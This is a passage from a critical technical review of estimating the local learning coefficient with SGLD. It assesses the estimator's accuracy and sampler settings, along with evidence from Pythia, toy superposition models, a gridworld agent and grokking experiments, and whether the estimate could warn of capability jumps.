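Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the sampling chains, but Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, set γ to 300 to estimate the LLC of Pythia models, a family of open language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They also abandoned β = 1/log n, which they call the only principled setting, because it was too small for stable estimates. The factor nβ in the estimator should in principle cancel the effect of changing β, but they report that the estimates change in practice. They cite a proof by Chen and Murfet that the temperature determines how much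 detail of the landscape the estimate captures.

| Study and network | nβ | γ | Steps per chain | Curvature at which a direction counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks of about 100 million parameters | about 72,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 0.000014 |
| Cullen and colleagues, small network learning modular addition | 30 | 5 | 700 | 0.17 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters | 30 | 300 | 100 | 10 |

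The last column comes from the bowl formula. The table shows that the estimator's most successful test used settings very different from those for language models. It does not rank the three studies by accuracy, because typical curvatures differ between networks and the Pythia study used a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each parameter.

### Checks against known answers

That test used deep linear networks, the largest models whose learning coefficients mathematicians can calculate. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the coefficient in terms of the layer widths and the rank of the matrix the network computes. The cross-shaped loss (w₁w₂)² comes from the smallest such network, which has one unit in each layer and a target of zero.

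Lau and colleagues randomly generated 545 such networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to about 100 million parameters. Each network produced its own training data, so its weights were a global minimum of the loss. The estimates followed the true values closely across the whole range. They remained accurate when the researchers retrained the networks and estimated at the minimum that training found, which is closer to how people use the method.

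This is good evidence that SGLD can work in very high dimensions, but the conditions were favourable. Every estimate was made at or near a minimum, and the recommended settings come largely from experience with these same networks. The researchers tuned the sampler separately for each size class, and some chains still diverged. Nobody knows the true learning coefficient of a transformer, so the sampler can't be tuned to match it.

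Lau and colleagues also compared SGLD with the exact sampler, which uses all the data at each step, on a small ReLU network. The two agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, so using small batches did little harm there. In another test, they multiplied one layer's weights by a constant and divided the previous layer's by the same constant, which leaves the function unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to adjust the sampler by hand for the known constant because the standard version would have needed impractically small steps. The LLC itself does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but the basic estimator has that property only with such an adjustment.

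Exact learning coefficients can now be computed for many more models with two parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial loss in two variables. The algorithm plots each term xᵃyᵇ as the point (a, b), adds every point that can be reached from it by moving up, right or both, and takes the smallest convex region containing all these points. If the diagonal enters this region at (δ, δ), the LLC is 1/δ. For example, the region for the loss w₁²w₂⁴ has a single corner at (2, 4), so the diagonal enters at (4, 4) and the LLC is 1/4.

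The diagram sometimes gives the wrong LLC until the coordinates are changed. For (x − y)² it gives 1, but using x − y as a coordinate turns the loss into a single square, whose LLC is 1/2. Earlier procedures for finding the right coordinates could run forever on some polynomials. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify those cases and prove a limit on the number of steps. They offer the results as ground truth for calibrating samplers, since SGLD has no guarantee of convergence in this setting. These test cases have only two parameters, but a sampler that gets them wrong is unlikely to be accurate on a transformer.

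*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) provides a one-sided check for somewhat larger models. It proves upper bounds on the LLC at certain singular solutions, including ones where the network has more hidden units than it needs. One example is a network with one input, three hidden units with the smooth "swish" activation, and one output, where the correct output is always zero. When all six weights are zero, the bound is 1, compared with an LLC of 3 for an ordinary bowl with six parameters, so a sampler that returned 2 there would be wrong. With one input unit, the bound equals the previously known values, but with more inputs it can be higher than the true LLC.

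Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for a less artificial case, a network with squared activations that adds numbers modulo a prime p. With K hidden units, a typical solution that has learned the task should have an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. Their estimates at the end of training rose in proportion to both p and K. This is a weak test of the formula, because the parameter count, 3pK, rises in the same way. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408. Cullen and colleagues treat their estimates as correct only up to a scale that depends on the estimator, so they do not rely on the absolute values, and they keep the sampler's settings the same in all runs.

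When there is no formula for a network's learning coefficient, researchers can still check that the estimate moves in the expected direction. Lau and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet18 with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum, all of which researchers believe favour simpler solutions. The LLC estimates fell and test accuracy rose, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. They tuned the sampler once for each group of runs and removed the few negative or divergent results by hand. In a transformer with 3.3 million parameters, the estimates at the end of training were very similar across ten seeds. This shows that the method is repeatable, but it doesn't rule out a sampler bias that affects every seed.

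### Pythia and the description-length test

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on large language models by asking how far one can compress them. Their theory extends the minimum description length principle, which measures a model by the length of the message needed to send it along with the data. The sender first describes a setting of the parameters and then encodes the data using the model's predictions. They prove that, for n examples, there is a code whose length exceeds the ideal by

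λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

which is the complexity part of the free energy formula. The sender can describe a simpler solution less precisely.

The same reasoning suggests that coarsely rounding a network's parameters should raise its loss less if its LLC is low. To test this, the researchers restricted each parameter to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. They did this for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with R² of at least 0.98 for the checkpoints in the fit.

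The researchers left some checkpoints out of these fits, and the result is less impressive than the R² suggests. In most of the models, the LLC estimate and the number of values needed both rise smoothly throughout training. The paper notes that plotting the number of values needed against the training step gives a similar curve. Anything else that rises steadily during training might therefore have fitted nearly as well. A stronger test would compare checkpoints with the same amount of training but different LLCs, or look for a step at which both quantities change direction.

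Other forms of compression gave mixed results. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, higher LLC estimates mostly went with lower compressibility, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model the relationship levelled off late in training. Adding noise in proportion to each parameter's size gave roughly the expected pattern. Adding the same amount of noise to every parameter gave a more complicated one, perhaps because parameter sizes change during training. Results from removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with the LLC.

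The absolute values are clearly a problem. The Pythia estimates are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and Urdshals and colleagues list them as unrealistic. An LLC of 500 would mean that, once the loss tolerance is small, halving it again adds only about 500 bits to the description of the entire network. The sampler settings can explain at least part of the underestimate. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, a bowl-shaped direction with curvature 0.1 contributes about 0.005 to the estimate instead of 0.5. If a large network has many such directions, the sampler misses nearly all of their complexity.

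### Checkpoints that are not minima

Most checkpoints are not at a local minimum, but the estimator subtracts the loss at the checkpoint as if no nearby loss were lower. When the sampler moves to points with lower loss, the estimate can be negative. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull back to the checkpoint. All three limit how far the sampler moves, so they can hide the problem without solving it.

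Cai calculates the effect for a loss that is an exact linear slope with gradient g. The standard estimate is then

−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ.

Making γ a hundred times smaller makes this number a hundred times larger, even though the landscape has no curvature. At such a checkpoint, the measurement partly reflects the localisation strength.

In 2019, Toru Imai proposed an alternative formula that doesn't subtract the checkpoint's loss. In the ideal case described earlier, the excess loss has an average of λ/(nβ) and a variance of λ/(nβ)², so a researcher can estimate λ as (nβ)² times the variance of the loss. Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change the variance, so the checkpoint doesn't have to be the lowest point.

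However, the variance is much more sensitive to noise than the standard estimator, where noise from the choice of batch averages out. If the program measures each loss on a small batch, that choice adds variance, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies. Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures the loss at each sampled point on several fresh batches. Differences between the losses at the same point can only be noise, so the program uses them to estimate the noise and subtracts it from the variance.

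In a toy test on the loss u², the correct answer at the sampler's step size was 0.554. The uncorrected variance gave 6.83, while SIVE gave 0.58. A cruder method, which subtracted the lowest noisy loss observed, gave 11.0 because the lowest of many noisy measurements is nearly always too low.

Cai then trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared five ways of processing the samples. The table gives the averages.

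| Measure | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard estimate (average loss minus loss at the checkpoint) | −3,161 | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss minus lowest sampled loss | 235 | 117 | 91 |
| Average loss minus lowest loss sampled at the final checkpoint | 4,323 | 503 | 91 |
| Uncorrected variance | 3,084 | 801 | 559 |
| SIVE | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |

The five measures did not even move in the same direction. Between epochs 1 and 40, the standard estimate rose and the other four fell. Between epochs 40 and 100, the standard estimate and SIVE rose while the other three fell. Batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40. This noise shrank later in training, which concealed the rise in SIVE seen in all five networks.

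SIVE thus removes both the dependence on the checkpoint's loss and the batch noise that comes with using the variance. It does not correct the sampler's path, so errors from long steps, noisy gradients or short chains remain. It also does not remove the effect of a slope. For the exactly linear loss, it should return (nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is the standard estimator's value with the sign reversed. The late rise in SIVE also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss fluctuations. Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic that depends on the chosen scale, rather than as an estimate of the LLC at every checkpoint.

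### What an LLC curve costs

Estimating the learning coefficient once for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. A curve with 100 checkpoints would take about 350 processor-hours. Each estimate runs four chains of 100 steps, with 32 texts of 2,048 tokens per step. This comes to about 26 million tokens, a very small fraction of the number used to train such a model.

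This is practical for small networks because the chains are short. In one of Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 experiments, each estimate used 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images, and they made one estimate for every 1,000 training steps with batches of 512. Sampling therefore processed 12 times as many images as training did. All 208 ResNet18 experiments, including training, took only about 287 processor-hours, but the computation would be an obstacle for a frontier model. SIVE needs more computation because it evaluates each recorded point on several batches (64 in the toy test).

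### Comparing estimates along one run

If the sampler's settings stay fixed, many errors affect neighbouring checkpoints similarly, so a change in the estimate can be informative even when its absolute value is wrong. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing models that share a context. Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only within a single model, using the same settings throughout training, and hypothesise that the effect of temperature does not distort such comparisons. Comparing the absolute LLCs of two models from different studies is much less justified, particularly if the researchers used different values of γ and nβ.

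Keeping the settings fixed does not keep the error constant. Suppose training sharpens one bowl-shaped direction, so its curvature rises from 1 to 100. Its true contribution to the LLC stays at 1/2, but with the Pythia settings its estimated contribution rises from about 0.05 to about 0.45. If many directions sharpen together, the estimated LLC will rise even though the network's degeneracy has not changed. A change in slope or a sampler that becomes unstable partway through the run can also shift the estimate.

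A researcher can test for some of these errors by repeating the estimates with other settings. Cai did so at four localisation scales, each twice as wide as the last. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell on average at the three narrowest scales and rose at the widest. SIVE rose on average at all four, and it fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and scale. A turn that appears at several scales is less likely to result from one choice of γ, though it could still come from the slope.

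## Toy models in which the jumps are known

A few models are small enough that researchers can work out their solutions in advance, watch training move from one to another, and estimate the LLC along the way. They can then check whether each solution has its own LLC. This isn't possible for a large model, because nobody can list the solutions it might pass through during training.

### Polygons in a small autoencoder

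Chen and colleagues used the toy model of superposition, a network that Elhage and others introduced in 2022 to study how a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The network receives six numbers, compresses them into two and tries to reconstruct the original six. In each example, one of the six is a random value between 0 and 1 and the others are zero. The output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

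where x is the input, W is a matrix with two rows and six columns, and b contains six biases, which makes 18 parameters in total. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that stands for one feature. When a feature is active, every output responds according to how closely its own arrow points in the same direction, so two arrows at an acute angle interfere.

Four arrows at right angles do not interfere. To represent a fifth or sixth feature, the network has to squeeze the arrows closer together and use negative biases to suppress the interference. Chen and colleagues proved that various regular polygons of arrows are critical points, where the loss landscape is level. They describe 18 families of such points for this network, five of which are in the table. For a "guessed" feature, the network always outputs the average value, 1/12.

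| Arrangement of arrows | Features left over | Loss | True LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | two ignored | 0.111 | unknown | 5.3 (0.04) |
| Square with a guess | one guessed, one ignored | 0.104 | unknown | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | one ignored | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| Pentagon with a guess | one guessed | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | none | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

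The true LLC is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating the whole hexagon doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 constrained directions and an LLC of 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can vary within limits, which frees three more parameters and lowers the LLC to 7. In the version of the pentagon that guesses the sixth feature, those three parameters are fixed again, because the arrow must have zero length and the bias must be exactly 1/12. The count fails for the squares because the loss is not smooth enough there.

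All three estimates that can be checked against a true value were too high, by 0.5 to 1.4. To get even this close, Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size separately for each group of solutions with similar loss, and discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the solution itself. Both steps require knowing which solution the network has reached.

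The table also shows that different solutions can have the same LLC. The hexagon represents a feature that the pentagon with a guess does not, and its loss is 22 per cent lower, but their true LLCs are equal. A network that jumped from the pentagon with a guess to the hexagon would gain an ability without any change in its LLC. Chen and colleagues never saw training make this jump, but the theory does not rule out such pairs in other models.

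### Bayesian sampling and gradient descent in the same network

The free energy formula predicts that the Bayesian posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 601 examples. Without the constants, which here come from the prior, the formula would put the crossover at about 445. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior at many dataset sizes, with ten random datasets for each size, and sorted the samples by the shape of their arrows. The hexagon took over from the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, which fits the formula only when the constants are included.

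They trust the comparison only above about 400 examples, because with fewer, many samples lay between the known solutions and were hard to classify. With far more data, the sampler got stuck. At 4,000 examples, most of its chains started near the pentagon-with-a-guess solution and rarely left, even though the hexagon had a much lower free energy.

For gradient descent, they trained the network on a fixed set of 1,000 examples, starting it close to a square so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions. The loss had long plateaus, and on each one the arrows matched a catalogued solution. In the main example, training went from one version of the square to another and then to the pentagon. At each transition the loss dropped and the estimated LLC rose. The same happened in seven further runs, the only ones with a transition in a set of 30 seeds. In another 400 runs, started from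 posterior samples, lower losses also generally went with higher LLC estimates.

Gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior pass through the same solutions but move between them differently. Gradient descent never went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the main transition in the posterior, but it did go from the pentagon to the pentagon with a guess. At 1,000 examples, the posterior probability is highest for the hexagon, then the plain pentagon, then the pentagon with a guess, so training moved to a less probable solution. The guess lowers the loss slightly and is easy to reach by adjusting one bias, and gradient descent does not penalize the added complexity.

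Chen and colleagues checked eight transitions observed in training against the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires each one to have a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. Six passed, and two were inconclusive because their Bayesian transitions would occur at very small dataset sizes, where small errors in the LLC or the constants determine the result. This is fair support for the hypothesis, but it doesn't predict when training will jump.

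The training curves are also too coarse to show whether the LLC moved first. The researchers estimated it every 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and smoothed the curve over six estimates, or 180 epochs. If the smoothing window was centred on each point, a sudden rise would appear to start up to 90 epochs early. They also did not count how often the estimate rose in runs without a transition, so they could not give a false-alarm rate.

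Some of the estimates during training were negative because, at the most degenerate squares, the sampler moved to a different solution with a lower loss. Smaller steps fix this, but Chen and colleagues could not choose them in advance because they did not know which solutions a run would visit. They used one step size throughout and relied on the order of the estimates, which still matched the order of degeneracy. A developer monitoring a new model would have to do the same, but without a list of known solutions to check the order against.

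### From loss to regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards, so there is no fixed set of correct answers from which to calculate a loss. The agent's regret is the difference between the best achievable expected reward and its own. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extends the LLC to this setting by replacing the loss with regret in the volume law. The researchers prove that the free energy formula still holds, where n is the number of recorded attempts the agent has made at the task. The proof assumes that the environment responds predictably to each action, or at least that luck never earns an agent more than the best policy would.

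Their test environment is an 11-by-11 grid with a mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which shrinks the longer it takes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of the episodes and on a random square in the rest. The agent was a convolutional network trained with a standard policy-gradient method. Because the grid is small, the researchers could calculate the regret exactly and inspect what the mouse would do in every position.

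Training usually passed through three phases. The researchers trained 25 networks that differed only in their seed and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
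| 3 | takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The average estimates for the phases are far apart, but a single estimate can be ambiguous. A value of 200 is about one and a half standard deviations above the mean for phase 2 and equally far below the mean for phase 3, so you could not tell from that value alone whether the mouse was looking for the corner or the cheese. The change within one run is more informative, because the estimate rose rapidly at each transition.

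The complexity measure rose together with the change in policy. Elliott and colleagues did not measure a lead time, which would not be simple because when the jump is said to occur depends on a threshold. They counted a network as having entered a phase once the distance between its policy and that phase's ideal policy was within 15 per cent of the maximum possible. Tightening this threshold to 8.5 per cent lengthened the measured gap between phases 1 and 2 by up to 43 per cent. A monitor could therefore appear to give a long warning only because the researcher defined the jump strictly.

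The overall size of the network's weights cannot explain the steps in the LLC curve, because it grew steadily from about 70 to 77. The LLC was also not just a rescaled copy of the regret. In the 23 runs that showed all three phases, the two jumps raised the LLC by different amounts per unit of regret, and a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.0001). The LLC estimate also fell slowly in the second half of phase 3 while the policy stayed almost the same, which the researchers attribute to the network representing the policy in simpler ways.

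### A change that regret does not show

The most interesting result for safety comes from a second set of estimates. The researchers again used networks trained with the cheese in varying places, but estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. In those episodes, going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same, so phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. An evaluator who tested the mouse only in such episodes would see no difference between the two phases.

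The LLC estimate nevertheless often showed a spike or a sudden change of slope when the network moved from phase 2 to phase 3. This is probably because the sampler perturbs the parameters, so the estimate depends on how the network produces its behaviour. A network that locates the cheese before moving can fail in more ways than one that always heads for the corner.

This comes closer than anything else in these toy models to detecting an ability for which nobody has written a test, but it is still weak evidence that a monitor would work. The estimates varied much more within each phase, and from seed to seed, than those made on the full range of episodes. The researchers say the signal was frequent but don't give a rate, and they found it in plots that already had the phases marked. They suggest that better sampler settings might reduce the noise. Each ordinary estimate already used 144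 million simulated episodes (five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step), so getting a cleaner signal could take a lot of computation even in an environment as simple as a mouse on a grid.

Predicting the first jump turned out to be possible without the LLC. Let α be the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese and h the agent's effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) if each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ. Elliott and colleagues found that the number of training steps before phase 2 is approximately

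−180 + 688α + 15.1h.

For the main experiment, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, this gives about 990 steps. The formula's largest error was 9.1 per cent, but the researchers fitted it to the same runs, so it might do worse on new settings. An LLC monitor would still have to beat it, as it would Aoyama and Wilcox's formula for induction heads.

The path after phase 1 also varies. With α = 0.7 and γ = 0.98, some seeds went through phase 2 and others jumped straight to phase 3. A forecaster would want to tell these two groups apart during phase 1, but the study does not test whether their LLCs differ then.

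### Testing free energy as a clock

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether the free energy difference between two solutions determines how long training takes to move from one to the other. The proposal borrows from Arrhenius's law. If a network has memorised its training data at step i and generalises at step j, the hypothesis is

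j − i ∝ exp(β(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)),

where F is the free energy at each step and β depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

The first test used addition modulo 53. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on 40 per cent of the addition table, and 168 of them grokked. For each of these 168, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the delay. The fitted line sloped downwards, with a low R². Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis.

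That reading is doubtful, because the formula predicts an upward-sloping line when β is positive. The paper also describes Fᵢ − Fⱼ as negative, although it would be positive if the free energy fell, so the plot may use the opposite sign. It is therefore unclear whether larger drops in free energy went with longer or shorter delays. In either case, the low R² means that the free energy explained little of the variation.

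The second test used 60 networks from the toy model of superposition. Here Lakkapragada had to locate the transitions automatically, by smoothing the loss curve and looking for segments that contained at least 10 per cent of the total fall in loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method, but downwards with a cruder one that did not smooth the curve. Lakkapragada rightly calls the result inconclusive.

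A deeper problem is that Arrhenius's law concerns the barrier between two states, not the difference between their energies. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and ordinary pressure, but diamonds last because the barrier to becoming graphite is so high. Similarly, the free energies of the memorising and generalising solutions don't determine the barrier between them, and Lakkapragada lists estimating that barrier as an open problem.

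Excluding the 332 networks that did not grok may have weakened the test further. Many of them may have grokked with more training, and leaving out the longest delays can flatten or distort any relation between delay and free energy. A standard survival analysis would include these networks and record each one's delay as longer than its training run.

The free energies are also uncertain, because with about 1,120 training examples an error of 1 in the LLC changes the free energy by about 7. Lakkapragada tested the estimator on linear networks of limited rank, whose LLC is known, and found the expected curve, but with coefficients about 13 per cent too low. For polynomial models the estimates were also too low, especially when the inputs came from a narrow interval. This is probably because the estimator counts almost flat directions as degenerate. Between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the mean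 square of x²⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the loss hardly responds to its coefficient. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs creates real degeneracy, but this cannot be right for the true loss, because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

Even a perfect fit would have explained the delays only in hindsight, since the calculation uses the LLC after the jump.

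### What sets the waiting time

Escape time does follow an exponential law when researchers vary the noise and keep the barrier fixed. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 170-parameter network that gets trapped in a local minimum, where its solution is simpler and lower in rank than the best one. The researchers kept the batch size at 64 and varied the learning rate over a tenfold range. The logarithm of the escape time increased almost linearly with batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991).

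But the landscape alone would have given a badly wrong forecast. The barrier along the easiest path out of the minimum was about 0.003, but the barrier inferred from the escape times was far higher. The paper attributes the gap to the other 169 directions, because a narrow exit is hard to find even when it is low. The researchers could therefore calibrate the law only by watching many networks escape.

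The LLC may still have a part in such a law. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) derives the average time that Langevin dynamics, the continuous version of the noisy process behind SGLD, takes to leave a degenerate basin through an ordinary saddle. The learning coefficient affects this time even when the barrier height is fixed, because a more degenerate basin has more volume and the system spends more of its time away from the exit. At a temperature of 0.01, lowering the LLC by 1 lengthens the wait about a hundredfold if nothing else changes, and raising the barrier by 0.046 would have the same effect. A forecaster would therefore need to know the barrier height as well as the LLC, and the LLC estimator doesn't measure barrier height.

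Applying the formula to real training requires more assumptions. The paper notes that one would first have to show that the memorising and generalising solutions lie in separate basins with a barrier between them. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews a theory that accounts for the uneven noise of ordinary training. In that theory, the escape time depends on the logarithm of the loss at the barrier and follows a power law in the learning rate instead of an exponential one. *The Kinetics of Training* points out that production runs use optimisers whose updates also depend on earlier gradients, which the classical escape theorems do not cover.

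### Scaling up from listed solutions

Chen et al. and Elliott et al. both designed their experiments to produce clear jumps. Chen et al. started their networks near a square, and Elliott et al. chose the settings under which the most runs showed two transitions. These choices make sense for testing whether the LLC separates known solutions, and on the whole it does. But the experiments don't show how often training in general moves between such distinct solutions.

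The jumps were also large relative to the size of the networks. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon constrains three more of only 18 parameters and raises the true LLC by 21 per cent. In the gridworld, each jump multiplied the average estimate by at least 2.6. A new ability in a large language model might involve a tiny fraction of the parameters, and the sampling error might not shrink in proportion. Even with a sampler tuned to the known solution, the standard deviation of the pentagon's estimate was 0.85, more than half of the 1.5 difference between the pentagon and the hexagon.

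## Grokking experiments

Grokking experiments use larger networks than the toy models, and researchers can date the jump from test accuracy without using the LLC. In 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a one-layer transformer learned to add modulo 53 from half of the addition table. It passed 99 per cent accuracy on that half at epoch 93, but didn't reach 90 per cent on the other half until epoch 1,637.

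Grokking is a fair test for a monitor because the network keeps changing after training accuracy has reached its maximum. Training accuracy therefore can't be used to predict the later jump in test accuracy. *ILDR* (2026), which proposes a different grokking alarm, describes the network's internal representations as reorganising long after the standard metrics have flattened. The LLC estimator needs only the training data, so it could in principle detect that change. Researchers can measure test accuracy directly in these experiments, but grokking stands in for the harder case in which a model is about to gain an ability that nobody has a test for.

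### The first measurements on modular addition

In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, a hackathon project, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) estimated the LLC of networks that had learned to add modulo a prime p. The estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to p and were within a factor of two of the value they expected from theory. The networks often contained several independent copies of the addition mechanism. At the largest prime, the number of copies ranged from four to seven, but the LLC estimates stayed within about 10 per cent of each other.

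For comparison, they trained networks on tables filled in at random, except that swapping the two inputs left the answer unchanged. A network has to memorise these tables because they follow no other rule. The LLC estimates for these networks grew roughly with the square of p, as does the number of table entries. Doubling p would therefore double the LLC of a network that has found the rule and quadruple that of one that has memorised the table. The quadratic pattern was clearest up to p = 25 and less regular above that, where the networks had trouble fitting the whole table.

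These results are good evidence that the LLC can separate memorising from generalising networks after training, but the evidence from during training is weaker. At most checkpoints the loss still slopes downhill in some direction, so Panickssery and Vaintrob restricted the sampler to directions perpendicular to the gradient at the checkpoint. They report that the estimates closely tracked the loss on unseen sums and detected the transition to generalisation. A commenter on the post couldn't tell from the same curve when generalisation began. The estimate did start to rise faster around then, but the commenter suggested that the falling training loss might explain this.

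The networks also generalised early in training, so there was little of the long plateau during which a warning would be useful. Panickssery and Vaintrob tracked only the generalising networks through training, although networks trained on the random tables would have served as blocked runs.

### Two basins in a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues studied the same task in a network simple enough to analyse by hand. Each hidden unit has one weight for every possible first number and one for every possible second number. It adds the weights for the two input numbers and squares the sum. The network has p outputs, one for every possible answer, and each is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values.

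Squaring is useful because it multiplies the two weights. If the weights vary as waves, the network can use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Waves also suit a sum that wraps around at p, because they repeat. Neel Nanda and others had found in 2023 that a transformer used this method.

Cullen and colleagues describe two ways the network can reach almost zero training loss. It can memorise, by leaving the hidden layer close to its random starting point and fitting the training data with the output weights alone, or it can generalise, by turning the hidden units into features suited to addition. Since both solutions fit the training data, their explanation of grokking requires the generalising one to have the lower LLC. They derive a formula for each solution's LLC in terms of K, the number of hidden units.

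| Solution | Weights counted | LLC | With p = 53 and K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | output weights only | between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising | all weights of every unit | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The second formula comes from counting constrained directions. A hidden unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so one direction is free and the other 3p − 1 are constrained. Each constrained direction adds 1/2 to the LLC. The count is right only if every unit is in use, the squared features are linearly independent, and small changes to one unit do not cancel changes to another. If some units are idle, Cullen and colleagues replace K with the number of units in use, which they call the effective width.

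The formula for the memorising network makes stronger assumptions, namely that the hidden layer is frozen and that the output weights fit the whole addition table, including the entries held out for testing. A network with such output weights would make no test errors, so the formula describes an idealised version of the memorising network in the experiment.

### Why the formulas do not predict the fall

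At face value, the formulas contradict the explanation. With 1,024 active units, the LLC of the generalising solution is about three times the memorising solution's maximum of 27,136, so the LLC should rise when the network groks. It would fall below that maximum only if the network used at most 343 of its units.

That is possible, but Cullen and colleagues also found that the final LLC estimate grows in proportion to K, even though networks of every width generalise. They conclude that a wide network is not just a narrow one with spare units attached. Both findings could hold if networks of every width used the same fraction of their units, and that fraction was below a third. Counting the active units before and after grokking would settle this. Even then, dropping idle units from the formula may go too far, because giving an idle unit some output weight changes the network's answers unless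 its input weights are all zero.

The comparison is also uneven because the memorising formula counts only output weights, while the generalising formula counts input weights too. If the hidden layer can change in both cases, as it can during training, the memorising LLC could be much higher than 27,136.

Another problem with the figure of 80,896 is that it is too high. The full table for p = 53 has 2,809 entries with 53 outputs each, so a perfect network has to get 148,877 numbers right. The formula covers the case where the perfect solutions form a smooth surface. In that case, each independent condition adds 1/2 to the LLC, so the total cannot exceed about 74,400. The derivation overcounts because it assumes that any change in a unit's quadratic function will change the outputs, but with these inputs some changes don't. For example, adding 1 to all of a unit's weights for the first number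 and subtracting 1 from all its weights for the second leaves every sum the same.

The limit is lower still for the LLC on the training data, which the sampler is meant to estimate. When the network trains on 40 per cent of the table, the limit is about 29,800 for any solution of this smooth kind, whether it memorises or generalises. A fall in the LLC at grokking would then have to come from extra degeneracy in the generalising solution that neither formula describes. This does not undermine the measured curves, but they have less theoretical support than the formulas appear to provide.

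The two groups' results for width also differ. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates were only slightly higher for networks with more than three times as many parameters. The difference in architecture may fully explain the disagreement, but the sampler may also contribute, since changing its settings altered Cullen and colleagues' estimates for the same network by orders of magnitude.

### The LLC curve during training

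For the main training-time experiment, Cullen and colleagues used p = 53, a width of 1,024 and 100 seeds. The LLC estimate rises early in training, then falls as test accuracy climbs. The sampler never uses the held-out part of the table. The same rise and fall appears with other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay (a penalty that pushes weights towards zero).

They suggest that training first lowers the loss quickly and ends up in a fairly sharp region. Once little loss is left to remove, the noise in training moves the network towards more degenerate solutions, which also generalise better. They present this as an interpretation and do not derive it from the dynamics of gradient descent.

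This is the best evidence so far that the LLC marks grokking in hindsight. It covers many seeds and settings, and the researchers kept the sampler fixed. But the turn may be less distinct in other networks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained a different small network on addition modulo 53. The LLC rose early and then declined smoothly for the rest of training, with no sharp break when the network generalised at about epoch 60.

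Another measure did drop abruptly at the transition. Bereska and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits the first one's activity into separate features, and calculate how many features the activity is effectively spread across. This number had a correlation of 0.908 with the LLC over training, but two curves that both mostly fall will correlate strongly even if only one of them drops suddenly. The researchers present the experiment as exploratory.

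### Whether the peak gives a warning

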